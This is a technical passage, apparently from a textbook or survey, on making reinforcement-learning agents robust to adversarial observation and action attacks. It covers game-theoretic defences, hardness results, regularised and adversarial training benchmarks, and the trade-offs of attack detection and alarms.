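A policy that withstands attack works even if the victim doesn't detect the attack. McMahan and colleagues treat the defence problem described earlier as a Stackelberg game, in which the victim commits to a strategy first and the attacker plays its best response.

One change to the meta-MDP turns this into a problem that a solver can handle. In the meta-MDP, the victim's action was a random draw from a fixed policy. In the game, the victim chooses its action in an extra subtime, after the attacker chooses the observation $o^\dagger$. Each step now has five subtimes instead of four, and only one player moves in each, so the game is turn-based. The attacker sees everything at its turns, while the victim sees only $o^\dagger$.

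The game is easier to solve when the players take turns, because a player who moves alone and can see the position only has to compare its options. When both move at once, as in rock-paper-scissors, each may have to randomise to avoid being predictable. If the attacker also wants to minimise the victim's value, the game is zero-sum and the victim loses nothing by committing to a strategy first. The victim's strategy in any Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, is then an optimal defence.

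### Why false observations make the problem hard

Finding a defence is harder when the attacker can falsify observations, because the victim no longer knows the true state when it acts. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal defence is then NP-hard. They show that a fast method for doing so would also find approximately optimal policies for POMDPs, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

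The argument starts with any POMDP. By enlarging the problem slightly, it is possible to assume that each state $s$ always produces the same observation, $o(s)$. Now build an MDP with the same states, actions and rewards, which the victim could normally observe in full, and add an attacker whose feasible set in $s$ contains one report only:

$$B(s) = \{o(s)\}$$

This attacker has no choices to make and reproduces the POMDP's observations exactly, so the best defence is the best policy for the POMDP. The difficulty comes entirely from what the victim can't see.

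This attacker is unusual because it often has to report a false state, whereas most published feasible sets include the true one. The result still holds if the attacker may also report the true state and wants to minimise the victim's value. The victim can respond to each true state as it would to the disguise, so the attacker gains nothing by reporting the truth. Because the attacker can also still use the disguise every time, the best value that a victim without memory can guarantee is unchanged.

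Many particular tasks may still be easy, but a designer shouldn't expect a fast method that finds a nearly optimal defence against false observations in every task.

### Working backwards from the last step

Without observation attacks, a victim in a fully observable environment always knows the state when it chooses an action. If the task also has a fixed number of steps, the designer can use backward induction, solving the last step first, then the one before it, and so on.

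For action attacks, let $V_h(s)$ be the victim's value from step $h$ onwards and $W_h(s)$ the attacker's. Once the designer has fixed the victim's policy from step $h+1$, the attacker's best replacements for action $a$ are

$$BR_h(s,a) = \arg\max_{a^\dagger \in \mathcal{B}(s,a)} \Big\{ g_h\big(s, a^\dagger, r_h(s,a^\dagger)\big) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a^\dagger)\, W_{h+1}(s') \Big\}$$

and the victim chooses its action by

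$$V_h(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{a^\dagger \in BR_h(s,a)} \Big\{ r_h(s,a^\dagger) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a^\dagger)\, V_{h+1}(s') \Big\}$$

The minimum handles ties, where several replacements are equally good for the attacker. McMahan and colleagues' main text calculates the attacker's gain from the reward for the intended action, but the version here uses the reward for the replacement, as their appendix does. On the lava grid, with 100 cells, 20 steps and 25 pairs of intended and replacement actions, the calculation needs about 50,000 comparisons.

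When the attacker minimises the victim's value, $BR_h$ drops out and the victim simply maximises the worst permitted outcome:

$$V_h(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{a^\dagger \in \mathcal{B}(s,a)} \Big\{ r_h(s,a^\dagger) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a^\dagger)\, V_{h+1}(s') \Big\}$$

A deterministic policy is enough here, because the attacker sees the chosen action before replacing it and randomising would hide nothing.

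The longer recursion fails to find an optimal defence for some attackers' aims, although McMahan and colleagues state that it works for any aim. As a small counterexample, suppose the shopkeeper who wants a delivery robot to pass his window can steer it left or right at a fork but can't interfere afterwards.

| Road and route | Robot earns | Shopkeeper earns |
|---|---|---|
| Left, directly | 10 | 0 |
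| Left, past the window | 9 | 5 |
| Right | 0 | 3 |

The recursion works backwards, so it starts with the robot's choice on the left-hand road, where the direct route earns 10 and passing the window earns 9. It selects the direct route. The shopkeeper would then earn nothing if the robot went left, so he steers it right, where it earns 0. The robot would have earned 9 if it had committed to passing the window, and nearly 9.4 if it had committed to passing it slightly more than 60% of the time, so randomising can help further.

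The proof assumes that improving the victim's later choices can never make the victim worse off. This is true if the attacker only wants to minimise the victim's value, but with other attackers, a later choice can also serve as a promise or threat that changes what they do earlier. The recursion is therefore reliable for value-minimising attackers. For others, it finds the best policy for a victim that can't commit in advance to making a worse choice later.

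### The defence on the lava grid

The victim's usual route crosses the unmonitored region at the top right, where the best attacks reduce its score from 3 to between 0 and −160. The defence policy that McMahan and colleagues compute takes the victim between the two unmonitored regions and still scores 3. It works against every attack surface because the victim never enters a cell where the attacker can act.

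This defence does not reduce the victim's reward, because the safe route is no longer than the old one. Every route that moves only right and down takes 18 steps, and an ordinary planner rates the lava-free ones equally. If the safe route needed two extra moves, the victim would arrive on step 20 and earn 1. If the unmonitored regions met in the middle and cut off the goal, the victim could still guarantee 0 by staying in its starting cell, but it would never reach the goal.

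### No policy is best everywhere

In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is the best one from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that this need not hold under false observations, using the three-state environment in which false reports reduce the optimal policy's value from 100 to 0. The states form a circle, and the victim can stay or move to the next one. It earns 1 for moving from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The attacker may report any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the worst-case values are as follows.

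| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stay half the time | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay 90% of the time | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The first four rows come from the paper, and the last is easy to calculate because false observations can't affect a policy that ignores its observations. To guarantee 100 from state 2, the victim has to stay whatever it sees, but then it earns nothing from state 1, so no stationary policy is best from both starting states. A designer who knows how likely each starting state is can still choose the policy with the best average.

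A victim that remembers its rewards could ignore its observations and stay once as a test. If it earns 1, it must be in state 2 or 3 and can keep staying. If it earns 0, it must be in state 1 and should move on once, then stay. This policy guarantees 99 from state 1 and 100 from the others.

### Training a policy that changes little

The best policy is hard to find, but the same paper's bound on the damage suggests aiming for one that responds almost identically to every observation in $B(s)$. Such a policy can't lose much, because the bound is proportional to the total variation distance.

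Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training objective, a technique known as regularisation. For a policy that draws its action from a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and fixed covariance $\Lambda$, the penalty is

$$\kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\!\top} \Lambda^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

where $\kappa$ sets its weight. Each term is the KL divergence between the victim's actions with the true observation and with the most disruptive false one. A small KL divergence also keeps the total variation distance small, since $D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. If a false reading moves the average steering command by 0.1 and the commands have a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is 0.02, and no set of actions becomes more than 10 percentage points likelier or less likely.

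A plain gradient search for the most disruptive $\hat s$ never moves if it starts at the true observation, because the penalty is flat there. Zhang and colleagues therefore either add random noise to the search or calculate an upper limit on how far the network's output can change. For agents such as DQN that take the highest-valued action, they use a different penalty, which keeps the best action ahead of the others throughout $B(s)$.

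They compared this with adversarial training, where the victim trains under attack. The table shows the average reward without an attack, then the lowest average under five attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Attacks in half of training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 733 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |

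Robots trained with this form of adversarial training could hardly walk. The attack used in training also had a poorly chosen objective. It searched for false observations that the victim's network rated as bad states, rather than ones that would make the victim act badly in its actual state.

The penalty did much better and also raised normal reward, but none of the five attacks plans ahead. In a later test, a Walker agent trained with this penalty averaged a reward of 2,775 under Robust Sarsa, one of the five, and only 997 under Sun and colleagues' director-and-actor attack.

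### Practising against an attacker that also learns

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues revisited adversarial training with a stronger attacker. Their method, which they call alternating training with learned adversaries, trains an attacker to minimise a frozen victim's reward, then trains the victim to withstand the frozen attacker, and repeats the cycle.

When the attacker's policy is fixed, the victim faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), because the attacker distorts the victim's observations of the true state as a faulty sensor would. The best policy for a POMDP generally uses the whole history of observations, so researchers gave the victim a recurrent network and found that it can be more robust than one without memory. On the small grid where misreporting the agent's position by one cell trapped the ordinary policy, a policy that used its history reached the target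 under the same attack.

That policy is the best response to only one attacker, though, and a new attacker could exploit it. Repeating the cycle is meant to remove such weaknesses, but it does not guarantee that the last attacker was close to the worst. The Ant robot, for example, had been trained against learned attackers, yet its reward later fell from an apparent worst case of 3,765 to 220.

### The price in ordinary performance

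Robust training can make an agent perform worse when it isn't under attack. Li, Lv and colleagues (December 2025) measured this on four simulated robots in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They compared ordinary training, training that directly maximises the worst-case value, and their own compromise, BAR-PPO. Each cell again gives the average reward without an attack, followed by the lowest under six attacks, including both learned ones.

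| Robot | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 2,101 → 1,001 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 → 336 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 1,709 → 1,648 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

Worst-case training reduced the robots' normal reward by between 32% and 72%. Li and colleagues also report robustness as the share of reward that an attack removes. The Ant trained for the worst case does very well by that measure, losing less than 4%, but its reward is low even without an attack. BAR-PPO's Ant loses 44% under attack and still earns far more than the worst-case Ant earns when it isn't attacked.

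They attribute the conflict to the training rather than the goal. Suppose the attacker can only show the victim false observations that have the same best action as the true one. A victim that always takes the best action then behaves the same under attack, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust. Training fails to find it because gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop where no small step helps. Under a strong attack, the fragile policies between a mediocre but stable policy and the optimal one earn less reward than either, so training gets stuck at the mediocre one. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a poor solution.

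BAR-PPO trains the victim against a weaker attacker and mixes in some ordinary training. Like the MAD attack, this attacker looks for the false observation that most changes the victim's action probabilities, rather than trying to minimise the victim's value. BAR-PPO beat worst-case training on both measures for all four robots. Worst-case training therefore did not find the best available trade-off, which supports the view that much of the performance loss came from the training method.

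Some of the conflict is real, however. In the three-state environment, the attacker's reports change the best action, and no stationary policy can earn 100 from every state both with and without an attack. The robots probably don't meet the condition exactly either, because their actions are continuous and the best command should change at least slightly with the observation. The unavoidable share of the remaining loss is unknown, and the figures under attack are only the lowest from six attacks.

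Training an agent to withstand attacks can lower its reward when there is no attack, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. For the Ant, worst-case training gives a higher average reward than ordinary training only if the worst attack occurs in more than 44% of episodes. For BAR-PPO, that threshold is about 6%. For the Hopper and the Walker, BAR-PPO gives a higher reward than ordinary training both with and without an attack.

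### How detection helps a robust policy

The two kinds of defence meet in the feasible set. McMahan and colleagues point out that even an optimal policy may be useless against an attacker who is too powerful, and that better detection restricts what the attacker can do. If detection reduces the feasible set from $\mathcal{B}$ to a smaller set $\mathcal{B}'$, and $N$ and $N'$ are the corresponding sets of attacks, then

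$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in N'} V^{\pi,\nu} \;\ge\; \max_\pi \min_{\nu \in N} V^{\pi,\nu}$$

because each policy has fewer attacks to survive.

In the three-state environment, suppose the victim installs a second sensor that reliably recognises state 1. The attacker can no longer pass off state 1 as another state, or another state as state 1. It can still make the victim confuse states 2 and 3, but this does no harm because the best action in both is to stay. The ordinary optimal policy, which guaranteed nothing before, now guarantees 100 from every state, even though the sensor exposes only the lies that change the best action.

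Better detection also does not always help. On the lava grid, monitoring the top-right region would restore the ordinary policy's score of 3, but it would not improve the score of a victim that already walks between the regions. A designer can either add the monitoring or switch to that victim's policy, whichever takes fewer resources.

The inequality assumes that the attacker minimises the victim's value. An attacker with another aim may respond to detection by switching to an attack that harms the victim more. For example, if the shopkeeper's gentle way of diverting the robot becomes detectable but his rough way doesn't, he may use the rough one instead.

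### What an alarm costs

An alarm protects the victim only if the victim acts on it. With the two-sensor check, the victim can discard a bad reading and carry on. After an alarm from CUSUM or the Bellman detector, the victim may have to stop, call an engineer or switch to a cautious policy, and a false alarm causes the same disruption.

A rough calculation shows how this cost should affect the detector's sensitivity. Suppose each response costs $c$, attacks begin once every $M$ steps on average, and an attack costs the victim $\ell$ per step until the alarm. With a mean time to false alarm of $T_0$ and an information rate of $I$, the avoidable cost per step is about

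$$\frac{c}{T_0} + \frac{\ell \ln T_0}{I M}$$

which is smallest when

$$T_0 = \frac{c\,I\,M}{\ell}$$

With $c = 100$, $I = 0.1$, $\ell = 1$ and $M = 100{,}000$, the best $T_0$ is a million steps, and an attack lasts about 138 steps before the alarm. If $c$, the loss from a response, were only 1, the best $T_0$ would be 10,000 and the delay would fall to 92 steps. Reducing this loss therefore also speeds up detection, because the victim can use a more sensitive alarm. The best $T_0$ is hard to find in practice because nobody knows $M$ and the attacker chooses $I$ and $\ell$.

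An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can also trigger the alarm deliberately. Suppose a drone earns a reward of 1 per step over 300 steps, and its detector is good enough that an attacker who stays hidden can reduce the total only to 240. If the drone lands at every alarm and earns nothing more, an attacker can trigger the alarm on the first step and leave it with almost nothing. If the drone instead switches to a slow mode that relies on a protected sensor and earns 0.5 per step, the same attack leaves it with about 150. The drone can guarantee 240 against attackers who need to stay hidden, but no more than about 150 against all attackers, so improving the slow mode may help more than improving the detector.

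An evaluator can test the policy, the detector and the response together by treating them as a single victim whose memory holds the detector's running total and whether the alarm has sounded. Solving the meta-MDP for that victim gives the worst-case value of the whole system, covering both attackers who hide and attackers who trip the alarm. Running the system without an attacker gives its ordinary value, which accounts for any reward lost to false alarms.
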